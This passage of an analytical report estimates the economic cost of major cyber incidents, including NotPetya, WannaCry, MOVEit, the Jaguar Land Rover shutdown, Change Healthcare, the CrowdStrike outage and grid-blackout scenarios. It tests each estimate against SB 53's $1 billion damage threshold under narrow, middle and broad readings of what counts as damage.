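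The evidence that customers lost money is much stronger than the evidence for the total. The paper's summary statistics imply that the affected customers earned about $558 billion a year, and 1.3 percent of that is $7.3 billion, which seems to be how the paper reached its figure. But the regression shows a fall of 1.3 percentage points in profit as a share of assets, which the paper itself describes as a quarter of the median firm's profitability. The customers had about $9.1 trillion in assets, and 1.3 percent of that is $118 billion a year, 16 times the paper's figure. A loss that large is implausible, and it arises because the regression gives small firms the same weight as very large ones.

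Statistical error adds to the uncertainty in the total. The method the paper appears to use gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about $0.7 billion to $14 billion. The design may also overstate the net cost to the economy, because some of the comparison firms could have gained business that the affected customers lost.

Adding the $7.3 billion in customers' losses to the six companies' $2.3 billion gives $9.6 billion, close to the White House figure of $10 billion. The match may be a coincidence, because the White House assessment came two years before the study and there is no sign that officials had measured customers' losses. If the White House figure does include those losses, most of it would count only under the broad reading.

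### NotPetya's cost to Russia

NotPetya also spread back to Russia, whose military had released it. In the same article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Johansmeyer estimated the damage there at about $245 million. Russian companies had published almost nothing about their losses, so he inferred them from losses elsewhere, in five steps.

1. He estimated that there were 20 Russian victims. The security company Group-IB had counted 80 in Russia and Ukraine together, and another firm, ESET, had found that 75 percent of infections were in Ukraine.
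2. He worked out what the attack had cost two Western companies as a share of annual revenue. The result was 0.65 percent for Merck and about 1 percent for Maersk.
3. He applied those rates to the two largest Russian victims, the oil company Rosneft and the bank Sberbank, and got a combined loss of $880 million to $1.4 billion.
4. He took 20 percent of the lower figure, or about $180 million, because neither company's main operations had stopped.
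5. He assumed that the largest victims bore the same share of the damage in Russia as in the West, 73.5 percent, which brought the total to $245 million.

The total depends largely on the percentage used in the fourth step, and Johansmeyer concedes that any choice would seem arbitrary. The total would be about $60 million at 5 percent and about $600 million at 50 percent. The second step is also doubtful because Merck's rate is based on a loss of $260 million, which he presumes is what remained after insurance, although the company's cost for 2017 was $670 million. If Maersk's 1 percent were the lower rate, the same steps would give about $385 million.

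None of these figures would come close to filling the gap in the $10 billion. They would matter more for an attack whose total was near the threshold, because an estimate built this way could move the total across the threshold without new evidence about any victim.

### WannaCry's $4 billion and $8 billion

Cyence produced both of the commonly cited cost estimates for WannaCry. In May 2017, within days of the attack, it put the potential cost at $4 billion, according to CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* (2017). Other groups predicted hundreds of millions of dollars. Victims had paid less than $100,000 in ransom by then, so nearly all of the cost in these estimates was for repairs and lost work.

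Reuters (2017) first reported the $8 billion figure on June 28, the day after NotPetya struck, as Cyence's estimate of the combined cost of WannaCry and NotPetya. On July 17, again citing Cyence, Reuters gave separate estimates of $8 billion for WannaCry alone and $850 million for NotPetya.

Cyence may have doubled its estimate for WannaCry in those three weeks, or someone may have reported the combined total as the figure for WannaCry alone. Dark Reading's *Catastrophic Cloud Attack Costs Would Rival that of Hurricane Damages* gives some support to the second explanation, because it covered the same July report by Cyence and the insurance market Lloyd's of London and still put WannaCry at $4 billion. Without a published method, $4 billion is the safer figure to attribute to Cyence, and any use of the $8 billion figure needs a caveat.

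A simple way to test these totals is to divide them by the number of infected machines. The head of Europol, the European Union's police agency, said in May that WannaCry had affected more than 200,000 computers. For comparison, Maersk reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, so its $300 million loss, which includes lost revenue, was about $6,100 per machine. Merck's $870 million loss was about $22,000 for each of its roughly 40,000 infected machines.

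| Total for WannaCry | Implied cost per machine |
|---|---:|
| $200 million to $900 million ("hundreds of millions") | $1,000 to $4,500 |
| $1.2 billion (Maersk's cost per machine) | $6,100 |
| $4 billion (Cyence, May 2017) | $20,000 |
| $8 billion (Cyence, according to Reuters in July 2017) | $40,000 |

The $4 billion estimate for WannaCry implies that losses per infected computer, averaged across some 150 countries, were nearly as high as at Merck, where NotPetya destroyed data and halted production. The $8 billion estimate implies losses per computer almost twice Merck's. Both seem too high for an attack that mostly struck computers with out-of-date software, especially since owners could restore many of them from backups.

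The test has limits. Cyence models whole economies and may not have reached its estimate by multiplying machines by a unit cost. The count of 200,000 was early, and a higher count would reduce the implied cost per machine. Organizations also switched off healthy computers to protect them, which cost money without adding to the number of infections. These limits could justify a total somewhat above $1.2 billion, but they aren't evidence for $4 billion.

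### The cost to England's National Health Service

The National Health Service (NHS) in England, WannaCry's best-known victim, provides a second check. Britain's National Audit Office reported in October 2017 that the health department did not know how much the disruption had cost. The auditors never estimated the loss themselves, though it is sometimes described as audited.

A year later, the Department of Health and Social Care published its own estimate of £92 million, about $120 million at the time. Staff had been busy looking after patients during the attack and had not recorded the costs, so the department relied on broad assumptions. It put the value of lost patient care at £19 million and the cost of computer support at about £73 million, nearly all of it in the two months after the attack. Researchers at Imperial College London later compared hospital records and found a smaller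 loss of care, worth £5.9 million at the infected hospitals.

A $120 million loss for the NHS in England would be 3 percent of a $4 billion total. The rest would require about 32 more losses of that size. Few organizations are as large as the NHS or suffered as much publicized disruption, so this comparison also suggests that $4 billion is too high.

The NHS figures also show how the three readings would divide a loss. About four-fifths of the £92 million was for computer support, most of which would probably count under the narrow reading. The lost care is harder to classify, because a public health service doesn't lose profit when it cancels an operation. More than half of the roughly 80 NHS trusts that had to disrupt services were not infected. They had disconnected their systems as a precaution or relied on other systems that were down, and their lost work is the hardest to count under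 the middle reading.

### Multiplying by records: the MOVEit breach

Unit-cost estimates are least accurate for stolen data. In May 2023, a criminal gang exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a program for sending large files, and copied data from its users. By late August, the known victims included about 1,000 organizations and 60 million people. TechCrunch published an estimate of $9.9 billion, calculated by multiplying the number of people by $165, the average cost per stolen record in a yearly IBM study.

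IBM's average came from breaches of about 100,000 records or fewer, and IBM warned against applying it to breaches of millions. Its separate average for breaches of 50 million to 60 million records was $332 million, or about $6 a record. MOVEit may well have cost more than that, since 1,000 organizations each paid their own investigators and lawyers. But the gap between $332 million and $9.9 billion leaves little reason to trust the larger figure. Johansmeyer found two conflicting estimates for MOVEit in that TechCrunch article and consulted an insurance expert instead of choosing between them.

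The error comes from treating fixed costs as if they grew with the number of records. Suppose any breach costs a firm $3 million for investigators and lawyers, plus $2 for each record. A breach of 10,000 records then costs $3.02 million, or $302 a record. A breach of 60 million records costs $123 million, or about $2 a record. Multiplying 60 million by $302 would give about $18 billion, roughly 147 times the actual cost.

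*Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), a review of hundreds of publications that was written by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, contains a real example of the same problem. The telecom company Verizon divided the losses in 191 insurance claims by the number of records and got $0.58 a record. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, got $201 a record from breaches of up to 100,000 records. Applying these rates to MOVEit's 60 million people gives $35 million and $12 billion.

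CISA also used public sources to estimate the cost of 12 of the largest incidents, and found only a weak link between cost and size. The 2013 breach at Yahoo affected a billion people and cost $16 million, or less than two cents per person. The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures affected 47,000 people and cost $43 million, or more than $900 per person.

Much of a typical cost per record is for items that don't count under any of the three readings of SB 53, such as legal fees and credit monitoring. Even an accurate total for MOVEit could therefore be mostly irrelevant to the billion-dollar threshold.

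### What else CISA found in the cost studies

CISA wanted figures that could justify government spending on security, but concluded that most published totals were unsuitable. Estimates of the yearly cost of cyber incidents to the United States ranged from under $1 billion to $242 billion, and the upper end of one simulation reached $7.7 trillion. Some reports cited one another, and some companies published global totals without enough detail to check. CISA recommended building each estimate from the bottom up for the specific question being asked.

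The review also recommends using the median cost of an incident, because a few extreme cases pull up the average. This is good advice for a firm estimating the cost of a typical incident, but not for estimating total damage across many victims. In one set of 1,900 incidents, the median cost was $196,000 and the average was $19.1 million. Multiplying the number of incidents by the average gives the true total of about $36 billion, while using the median gives $372 million, about 1 percent of the true total.

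The data underrepresent attacks like NotPetya, which stop firms from working. They consist mostly of breaches of personal data, which the law often requires firms to disclose. Costs also accumulate for years, so published figures can become outdated. In October 2020 the review still listed Merck's loss at $310 million, based on a 2017 source, although Merck's cost for 2017 alone had turned out to be more than twice that. Estimators should check when each figure was last updated, even in a reputable review.

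### Both attacks under the three readings

Only three companies' figures help estimate the narrow total for NotPetya. Repairs were 26 percent of the loss at Nuance and 47 percent at Mondelez. At Merck, "additional costs" were 56 percent of the first figure it disclosed, but these included some manufacturing costs, so the share for repairs was probably lower. Applying 26 to 56 percent to the six companies' $2.271 billion in losses gives $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion. Damage in Ukraine and at undisclosed victims would add to that.

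The middle total is firmer. Even if repairs were only 26 percent of the six companies' losses, and only half of the rest was lost profit or extra expense, the middle total for the six would still be about $1.4 billion. Adding the customers' losses from the study by Crosignani and colleagues gives a broad total of $9.6 billion as a central figure, with a range from about $2 billion to $16 billion.

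Every worldwide total for WannaCry is a guess, and nobody has measured what the attack cost its victims' customers. Applying the same 26 to 56 percent to Maersk's $6,100 per machine gives repair costs of about $1,600 to $3,400 per machine, or $0.3 billion to $0.7 billion for 200,000 machines. The middle range extends from these repair costs to Cyence's $4 billion, and the broad range extends to the doubtful $8 billion.

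| Attack and reading | Estimate, in billions of dollars | Evidence or guess | More than $1 billion? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| NotPetya, narrow | 0.6–1.3 | Guess, from three companies' costs; covers six victims | Unclear |
| NotPetya, middle | 1.4–2.3 | Evidence, from disclosures; the lower end is a guess; covers six victims | Yes |
| NotPetya, broad | 2–16 | Evidence that customers lost money; the amount is partly a guess | Yes |
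| WannaCry, narrow | 0.3–0.7 | Guess; the NHS estimate covers about 0.1 | Probably not |
| WannaCry, middle | 0.3–4 | Guess | Unclear |
| WannaCry, broad | 0.3–8 | Guess | Unclear |

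## Measuring the losses when one company or software supplier stops working

In late August 2025, hackers broke into the computer systems of the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). The company shut its systems down, and its factories stopped production for five weeks. The attack had one direct victim, unlike WannaCry and NotPetya, which infected many organizations at once. Most of the cost came from cars that JLR didn't build. An estimate of such a loss has to start with how much the victim normally produces and how long it produced less, because a count of infected machines would be almost no help.

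### How the Cyber Monitoring Centre prices an attack

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit launched in February 2025, rates cyberattacks on the UK much as meteorologists rate hurricanes. According to WiredGov's *Cyber Monitoring Centre Launched*, its work has four stages: an initial review, data collection, modeling and categorization. Ideally, it finishes within 30 days of detecting an event.

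The Centre counts business interruption, data restoration, incident response, extortion payments, transferred funds and knock-on losses at other organizations. Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks* lists the Centre's exclusions as fines, legal liability, apology payments, loss adjusters' costs and harm to individuals. Nobody knows these amounts in the first weeks after an incident, and many of them only move money from one party to another. Most of the exclusions don't matter for SB 53, because fines and liability don't count under any of the three readings. Leaving out harm to individuals makes the total slightly too low for the broad reading.

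The category depends on the total loss and on how many UK organizations lost at least £1,000 each. Category 1 starts at £100 million (SCL, *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*), and Category 5 requires a loss of more than £5 billion and more than 136,000 such organizations (IT Brew, 2025). The Centre put the JLR attack in Category 3, in the £1 billion to £5 billion band (NFDA, *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact*, 2025).

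These bands don't match the billion-dollar threshold. At about $1.34 to the pound, the rate used in press reports on JLR, $1 billion is about £745 million. An attack that cost £800 million would therefore exceed the threshold but fall below the £1 billion line.

### The £1.9 billion estimate for JLR

The Centre published its estimate on October 22, 2025, about seven weeks after the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* reports that the Centre put the loss at £1.9 billion ($2.55 billion) across more than 5,000 UK organizations. Wells (2025), in *Jaguar Land Rover attack most economically damaging cyber event to hit UK*, gives the modeled range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and even the low end is about $2.1 billion. But a developer required to report an incident within 15 days could not have waited for this estimate.

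The Centre worked from public accounts, sales volumes and supplier data. It had no operational figures confirmed by JLR, according to Plant Services' *Cyberattack monitoring group estimates Jaguar hack cost UK $2.5 billion* (2025). Press reports give enough numbers to reconstruct the main steps:

1. JLR's UK plants normally build about 1,000 cars a day, as Hallam (2025), in *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*, notes, or 5,000 in a working week.
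2. The Centre put the cost to JLR's UK manufacturing at £108 million a week, or £540 million for five weeks, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *‘UK’s Most Damaging Cyber Event’*.
3. JLR's full share was more than half of the £1.9 billion, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR Cyberattack*. The slow restart, recovery work and other losses must therefore have added at least £410 million to the £540 million.
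4. Suppliers, dealers and other firms bore the rest. Spread over 5,000 organizations, that is less than £190,000 each on average.

The weekly figure equals £21,600 for each car not built, or about 30 percent of a typical JLR price of £72,000. The Centre seems to have subtracted the cost of parts and materials that JLR no longer needed, leaving lost profit plus costs that continued during the stoppage, such as wages.

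The estimate was sensitive to when production would return to normal. The Centre used JLR's restart after the first Covid-19 lockdown as a guide and thought full recovery might not come until January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*, but JLR's factories were back to normal by mid-November. On the other hand, the total includes no ransom, because JLR has not said whether it paid one.

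Leiserson (2025), in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, praised the Centre's speed and openness but noted that it would have to validate its first estimates as more data arrived. The Centre does not seem to have published a revision, and Computer Weekly still gave the figure as £1.9 billion in 2026. The Centre also does not seem to have estimated the cost of a comparable attack in 2026. RUSI's *Cyber Monitoring Centre* counts two assessments in 2025, one of JLR and one of an attack on retailers.

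### What JLR's accounts show

JLR reported the direct costs of the attack separately from its ordinary results, at £196 million for July to September (JLR, 2025) and £64 million for October to December (JLR, 2026). The total is £260 million, or about $350 million. January to March can't have added much, since one-off items of every kind came to a net £6 million that quarter.

JLR gave no figure for the profit it lost to the attack. Its annual profit before tax and one-off items fell from £2.5 billion to £14 million, according to JLR's full-year results (2026), but the attack caused only part of that fall. American tariffs, weak demand in China and the end of older Jaguar models also reduced profit. Results from the quarters before and after the disruption give a rough idea of how much these other factors contributed.

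| Quarter, in millions of pounds | Profit or loss | A year earlier | Fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| April–June 2025 | 351 | about 700 | about 350 |
| July–September 2025 | –485 | 398 | 883 |
| October–December 2025 | –310 | 523 | 833 |
| January–March 2026 | 458 | 875 | 417 |

Profit fell by between £350 million and £417 million in each of the two quarters when the factories ran normally. If other causes reduced JLR's profit by as much in each of the two disrupted quarters, they account for £700 million to £834 million of those quarters' combined fall of £1,716 million. The attack would then account for the remaining £0.9 billion to £1.0 billion. With the direct costs, JLR's loss comes to between £1.1 billion and £1.3 billion, or $1.5 billion to $1.7 billion.

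That fits the Centre's finding that JLR bore more than half of the £1.9 billion, although the accounts cover the whole world and the Centre counted only UK losses. The method is crude because tariff rates changed during the year and the last quarter may include sales that the attack had delayed.

### What official output statistics show

National statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on JLR or the Centre. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, recorded a 28.6 percent fall in motor-vehicle manufacturing in September 2025, which took 0.17 percentage points off that month's GDP. Britain produces roughly £240 billion of goods and services a month, so the fall was worth about £400 million in *value added*, which is the value of an industry's output minus the materials and services it buys from others.

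Later releases allow an estimate of the shortfall through November. ONS revised September's fall to 29.5 percent and found that output over the three months to November was 18.9 percent lower than over the previous three. STV News' *UK economy grows by 0.3% in November in steeper jump than expected* reported that output then jumped 25.5 percent in November. If output had been steady over the summer, these figures imply that it was about 23 percent below normal in October and 4 percent below in November. The three monthly shortfalls total 57 percent of a normal month's output, worth roughly £0.8 billion, or about $1 billion.

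This is less than half of the Centre's total. The Centre's total should be higher, because the industry figure omits the cost of JLR's computer repairs and the losses of its dealers and of suppliers in other industries, such as steel and logistics. But the industry figure also includes losses unrelated to the attack, such as those from the restructuring of plants that make commercial vehicles. Together with JLR's early return to normal production, the industry figure suggests that £1.9 billion is more likely too high than too low for the UK.

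Total GDP is too noisy to measure these losses. Statisticians first estimated that it fell 0.1 percent in September, which would have been consistent with a costly attack, but they later revised this to a 0.1 percent rise, mainly because of new data from drug companies.

### Revenue, profit and value added

Suppose a carmaker sells a car for £72,000 after buying £50,000 of parts, and the parts maker buys £20,000 of steel. If nobody builds the car, the three firms lose a total of £142,000 in revenue. The economy loses at most £72,000, because the price of the car already includes the parts and the steel. Adding up each firm's value added gives the same £72,000, with £22,000 from the carmaker, £30,000 from the parts maker and £20,000 from the steelmaker, if the steelmaker buys no inputs.

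An estimator can therefore use either the price of the final product or the value added at each firm, but adding the firms' revenues counts the same output two or three times. The relevant figure for the carmaker's own business interruption is £22,000, close to the £21,600 derived from the Centre's numbers.

Using profit margins, by contrast, understates the loss. David Bailey, an economist at Birmingham Business School, estimated JLR's lost revenue at £72 million a day and its lost profit at about £5 million, based on a profit margin of 5 to 7 percent, according to Car Dealer Magazine. Profit is what remains after paying for wages, buildings and machinery. A company still has to pay for most of these when its factory stops, so its loss is several times larger than its usual profit.

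### Sales that come back or go elsewhere

A carmaker can make up some lost output by working overtime. People in the industry told the Centre that JLR might run at 120 percent of its earlier capacity for three months. That would produce about 13,000 extra cars, roughly half of the 25,000 lost in five weeks. An estimate of the loss should subtract the profit on those cars and add the cost of the overtime.

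Dealers' stocks also reduced the loss. From October to December, JLR's shipments to dealers fell by 43.3 percent from a year earlier, but sales to customers fell by only 25.1 percent, according to JLR. In JLR's *Annual Report 2026* (2026), the finance chief wrote that lower stocks and a fuller order book would let the company recover some of the loss later. JLR had recovered little of it by March. Shipments in the first three months of 2026 were still 14.5 percent lower than a year earlier, according to JLR (2026), and retail sales were down by almost the same percentage.

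Some customers probably bought other cars instead. The attack left JLR's dealers unable to register or deliver cars just as new license plates were making September one of the busiest months for British dealers. Yet Britain had its best September for new car registrations since 2020, and the motor trade's output grew by 3.4 percent. A sale that moves from one British dealer to another is a loss to the first dealer but not to the economy. If the replacement car comes from a German factory, Britain still loses the manufacturing, but the world economy may lose very little.

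SB 53 has no rule for subtracting rivals' gains. A court would probably ignore them under the middle reading, which concerns what the victims lost. If a broad total is meant to measure the economic loss, subtracting rivals' gains makes it more accurate.

### How far to follow the supply chain

JLR has nearly 1,000 direct suppliers and thousands more further up the supply chain. In a study that JLR commissioned, Oxford Economics estimated that the company supported £17.9 billion of the UK economy in 2024. Five weeks of that is £1.7 billion. This figure is probably too high, because such studies usually include the shops and services where workers spend their wages, and a five-week stoppage only partly reduces that spending.

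The Centre counted only losses at UK operations, although JLR halted production worldwide and has plants in Slovakia, India and Brazil. SB 53's damage test isn't limited to one country, so an estimator applying it would need to add the losses abroad.

### How many days of stoppage cost $1 billion

A company like JLR would take between two weeks and more than half a year to lose £745 million, depending on what the estimator counts. The table divides that sum by five measures of the daily loss, with five working days to a week.

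| What is counted | Loss per working day, in millions of pounds | Working days to pass $1 billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| JLR's usual profit only | 5 | about 150 |
| JLR's UK lost profit and continuing costs | 21.6 | 35 |
| JLR's worldwide loss, from its accounts | 46–51 | 15–17 |
| Full price of the UK cars not built | 72 | 11 |
| All UK organizations, from the Centre's range | 64–84 | 9–12 |

The third and last rows spread the cost of the whole episode, including the slow restart, over the 25 working days when production had stopped completely, so they make short stoppages look too expensive. After a ten-day stop, dealers would still have cars to sell and the factories could catch up sooner. A more cautious guess is that the losses of JLR and its suppliers would pass $1 billion after three to four weeks.

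A long stoppage can also cause losses well below the threshold if less of the business stops. The retailer Marks & Spencer closed its online shop for about two months after an attack in April 2025, and hackers from the same group disrupted the Co-op supermarkets. The Centre estimated the combined cost of the two attacks at £270 million to £440 million (less than $600 million), according to CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2*. That is consistent with the companies' own figures of about £300 million lost at Marks & Spencer and £80 million in lost profit, on £206 million of lost sales, at the Co-op. The Centre combined the attacks partly because one group claimed both, but a court applying SB 53 could treat them as two incidents.

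### Why JLR fails the narrow test

If only property damage counts, no shutdown would be long enough to reach the threshold, because the cost of repairing systems depends on how much the hackers damaged and hardly grows while the factories stand idle. JLR's direct costs were £260 million, which probably includes legal fees and security improvements, so its known repairs cost at most about a third of the £745 million needed. According to the Centre, disruption to operations caused "virtually all of the financial loss".

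Stolen data could raise the narrow total, since SB 53 covers intangible property. The security executive Ilia Kolochenko suggested that stolen trade secrets might eventually cost more than the stoppage. JLR has acknowledged that hackers took some data, but nobody has published evidence that the data included valuable designs.

The attack on JLR, the most expensive cyberattack in British history, clearly passes $1 billion only under the broad reading, which counts all lost profit. Under the middle reading, which counts lost profit only if it follows from damaged property, a court might exclude much of the loss. JLR wrote in its annual report that it "proactively shut down our systems as a precautionary measure", and it has not disclosed how many of those systems the hackers had damaged.

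### Change Healthcare: delayed payments and lost income

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. It disconnected its systems after a ransomware attack in February 2024, and for weeks many hospitals and doctors could not bill insurers in the usual way. The company's own output was a small part of the business that the outage interrupted.

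UnitedHealth reported that the attack cost it about $3.1 billion in 2024, with around $2.2 billion spent on the response and the other $0.9 billion or so lost to disrupted business. The $22 million ransom makes little difference to the total. On UnitedHealth's figures alone, the attack passes $1 billion under the middle reading. It would pass under the narrow reading only if at least 45 percent of the response costs were for repair, and the company did not publish that share. The response costs included extra medical bills that UnitedHealth incurred because it had suspended some of its usual controls on care, and these bills are not property damage.

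The losses at hospitals are much harder to estimate. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals in March 2024, and 94 percent reported a financial impact. More than 80 percent reported an effect on cash flow, and nearly 60 percent of those put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more. If each of those hospitals, about 480 in all, lost $1 million a day for a month, the total would be roughly $14 billion.

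Most of that sum was late payment, however. A hospital that treats a patient in March and receives the insurer's money in May loses the use of the money for two months but still gets paid. If hospitals borrowed $14 billion for 60 days at 8 percent interest, the cost would be about $184 million. A loss estimate should include that borrowing cost, the claims hospitals never managed to collect and the staff time they spent on paper billing, rather than all the revenue missing in March.

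Emergency loans can also lead to double counting. UnitedHealth advanced around $9 billion to providers, and the federal government made early payments to doctors. These advances filled the gap in cash flow, so adding them to the hospitals' missing revenue would count the same loss twice. Only the interest and any unpaid loans are a cost.

### CrowdStrike: a faulty update at thousands of firms

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. Malicious code sent through the same channel would reach the same machines. The update disabled customers' own computers all at once, whereas JLR's suppliers lost money because JLR had stopped production. Computer Weekly reported that the Cyber Monitoring Centre, in a trial run of its method, put the outage in the same category as the JLR attack.

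The best-known estimate of the cost comes from Parametrix, a company that models and insures technology outages. It put direct losses at $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix judged that the update had disrupted about a quarter of these companies, or roughly 125, and modeled the losses industry by industry. The average loss was about $44 million per affected company, which comes to $5.5 billion for 125 companies, close to the estimated total. Health care lost $1.94 billion, banking lost $1.15 billion, and six airlines lost $143 million each, or about $860 million together.

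Delta Air Lines disclosed enough to test one part of the model. It lost $380 million in revenue and spent an extra $170 million, but saved $50 million on fuel because it canceled about 7,000 flights, for a net loss of $500 million. That equals 58 percent of the modeled total for airlines, which leaves an average of $72 million for the other five. This split is plausible because Delta took several days longer than its rivals to recover. Delta's loss also shows that an industry average can be badly wrong for a single company even if the total is about right.

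The $5.4 billion figure omits smaller firms, public bodies and nearly all companies outside the United States, so the worldwide economic loss was probably larger. Some of the losses would have shrunk later as customers rebooked flights and patients rearranged appointments. Insurers covered only a fraction of the total.

Nearly all of this was business interruption, because the computers worked again once technicians had removed the faulty file. The repairs cost $510 million if each machine took an hour of work at $60, or $1.02 billion if each took two hours. Both figures are guesses, so the narrow total could fall on either side of the threshold.

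A destructive update would be far more expensive to repair. Repairing the 8.5 million machines that CrowdStrike crashed would cost $14 billion to $29 billion at the rate of $1,600 to $3,400 per machine derived earlier from Maersk's losses. At those rates, malware that wiped between 3 and 7 percent of them would cause more than $1 billion in repair costs alone.

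## Pricing an attack on power or fuel supply

An American power company loses roughly $140 in sales for each megawatt-hour it fails to deliver, enough to run about 800 homes for an hour. Its customers can lose thousands of dollars because shops close, machines stop and food spoils. An estimate that started with the victim's own output, as the one for JLR did, would therefore miss nearly all of the harm. Analysts instead multiply the electricity not supplied by the *value of lost load*, the estimated cost to users of each megawatt-hour they don't receive.

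### What a missing megawatt-hour costs users

The consulting firm Brattle Group's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024), prepared for the Texas grid operator, reviews 11 studies and identifies four ways to measure the value of lost load. Researchers can ask customers what they would pay to avoid an outage, look at what customers spend on backup power, collect costs after real outages, or compare an economy's output with its electricity use. The last is the easiest to try. The United States produces about $30 trillion of goods and services a year and uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours, so each megawatt-hour supports roughly $7,500 of output. That figure doesn't account for spoiled stock or for work that people catch up on later.

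In spring 2024, Brattle surveyed 2,991 households and 1,711 businesses in Texas. It offered households a hypothetical backup service for a one-time fee and asked businesses to estimate what an outage would cost them. The average household would pay about $7 to avoid a one-hour outage, in which it would have used 1.8 kilowatt-hours, or about $4,000 per megawatt-hour. Larsen, Carney and Eto (2026), in *ICE Calculator 2*, asked similar questions of about 9,000 customers of utilities across the country.

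| Length of outage, in dollars per megawatt-hour | Texas households | Texas small businesses | Texas larger businesses | Texas average | National, households | National, businesses and institutions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 4,000 | 667,000 | 22,700 | 35,700 | – | – |
| 2 hours | 3,300 | 407,000 | 12,800 | 21,300 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| 8 hours | 1,400 | 196,000 | 6,500 | 10,400 | 3,100 | 52,000 |
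| 16 hours | 1,100 | 239,000 | 9,500 | 13,600 | – | – |
| 24 hours | – | – | – | – | 2,200 | 31,000 |

The cost per megawatt-hour usually falls as an outage gets longer, because much of the harm comes at the start. It varies far more between types of customer than with the length of the outage. Small businesses use 3 percent of the electricity in Texas but account for more than half of the average cost per megawatt-hour of an eight-hour outage. Without them, the average would be about $4,900.

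The mix of customers probably also explains much of the gap between the two surveys. For an eight-hour outage, the Texas figures imply a cost of about $14,600 per megawatt-hour across all businesses, less than a third of the national figure. Texas has many large industrial plants, which use so much electricity that even an expensive stoppage costs little per megawatt-hour.

Both surveys may overstate business losses. Brattle found that lost revenue was the largest cost in every sector, and businesses estimated their savings at 2.5 percent of costs or less. That seems low, since a shop that loses a sale still has the goods. Only 1.2 percent of the businesses Brattle contacted completed the survey. Brattle adjusted for industry, size and location, but could not adjust for the possibility that firms that fear outages were more willing to respond.

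### A 4-gigawatt outage lasting 24 hours

An attack that cuts off 4,000 megawatts of demand for 24 hours would leave users without 96,000 megawatt-hours. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, close to the Texas average for an eight-hour outage, the loss would be $960 million. It would pass $1 billion if the outage lasted just over an hour longer or if each megawatt-hour were valued at $10,500.

| Length of outage | Megawatt-hours lost | At $5,000 each | At $10,000 each | At $20,000 each | At $35,000 each |
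|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 hours | 24,000 | $120 million | $240 million | $480 million | $840 million |
| 12 hours | 48,000 | $240 million | $480 million | $960 million | $1.68 billion |
| 24 hours | 96,000 | $480 million | $960 million | $1.92 billion | $3.36 billion |
| 48 hours | 192,000 | $960 million | $1.92 billion | $3.84 billion | $6.72 billion |
| 72 hours | 288,000 | $1.44 billion | $2.88 billion | $5.76 billion | $10.08 billion |

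The unit value is constant within each column, although in the surveys it changes with the length of the outage. With the Texas averages, the same 4-gigawatt outage costs about $330 million after eight hours and $870 million after 16. With the national figures, and assuming households use 30 percent of the electricity as in Texas, it costs $1.19 billion after eight hours and $2.15 billion after 24. The outage passes $1 billion after about six hours on the national values and after more than 16 on the Texas values. An estimator should find out which customers lost power before choosing a unit value.

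Neither survey was designed for a regional blackout. Larsen and colleagues warn that their figures cover local outages of up to 24 hours and don't account for how many other customers are without power. In a regional blackout, nearby shops that would gain some of the lost sales in a local outage may be closed too, and firms that still have power lose suppliers and customers. Berkeley Lab, which runs the calculator built from the national survey, is working on regional economic models for such cases.

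Spoiled and damaged goods make up at most about a third of the $960 million, or about $320 million. In the Texas survey, lost revenue was the largest business cost and labor costs were about as large as spoilage, so spoilage and damage can't have exceeded about a third of the total. If the power company also spends $50 million on repairs, the total on the narrow reading is at most about $370 million. The middle reading adds the company's own lost sales, about $13 million. The broad reading adds the rest of the customers' losses, bringing the total to about $1.02 billion, which is over the threshold.

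### The "Business Blackout" scenario

The best-known estimate for a cyberattack on a power grid is much larger. It comes from *Business Blackout* (2015), a study by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies. In its scenario, malware damages 50 large generators in the northeastern United States, cutting power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC. Power returns to about half of the affected area within three days, but some places wait two weeks. The study also modeled two worse versions of the scenario.

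| | Base version | Longer outage | Most extreme |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Generators damaged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Weeks until 90 percent of power returns | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Electricity not supplied, in millions of megawatt-hours | 9.9 | 21.0 | 36.0 |
| Direct losses, in billions of dollars | 60.9 | 130.2 | 222.8 |
| GDP lost over five years, in billions of dollars | 243 | 544 | 1,024 |
| Insured property damage, in billions of dollars | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

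The often-quoted range of $243 billion to $1 trillion is the loss of GDP over five years. The direct losses, which the researchers calculated with values of lost load, are about a quarter of that or less. According to Lloyd's *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015), those values came from a survey of 267 business locations in Austria, because no American study was detailed enough. The researchers applied the values for a 48-hour outage to the whole blackout, which gives an average of about $6,200 per megawatt-hour, lower than the Texas average. The scenario's direct losses are large because about 100 times as much electricity is lost as in the 4-gigawatt example.

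Getting from $60.9 billion to $243 billion requires stronger assumptions. The researchers assumed that exports from the region stop during the outage and that consumption and labor productivity fall by half. They also cut market confidence by 5 percent in the base version and 20 percent in the most extreme one, then ran these shocks through an economic model. Some of the lost consumption would probably only be delayed. Losses from lower confidence would be hard to count even under the broad reading.

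Insured property damage in the base version consists of $633 million for generators, $595 million for perishable stock and $465 million for the contents of homes, mostly spoiled food. The scenario would therefore pass $1 billion under the narrow reading, but damage to generators alone would not.

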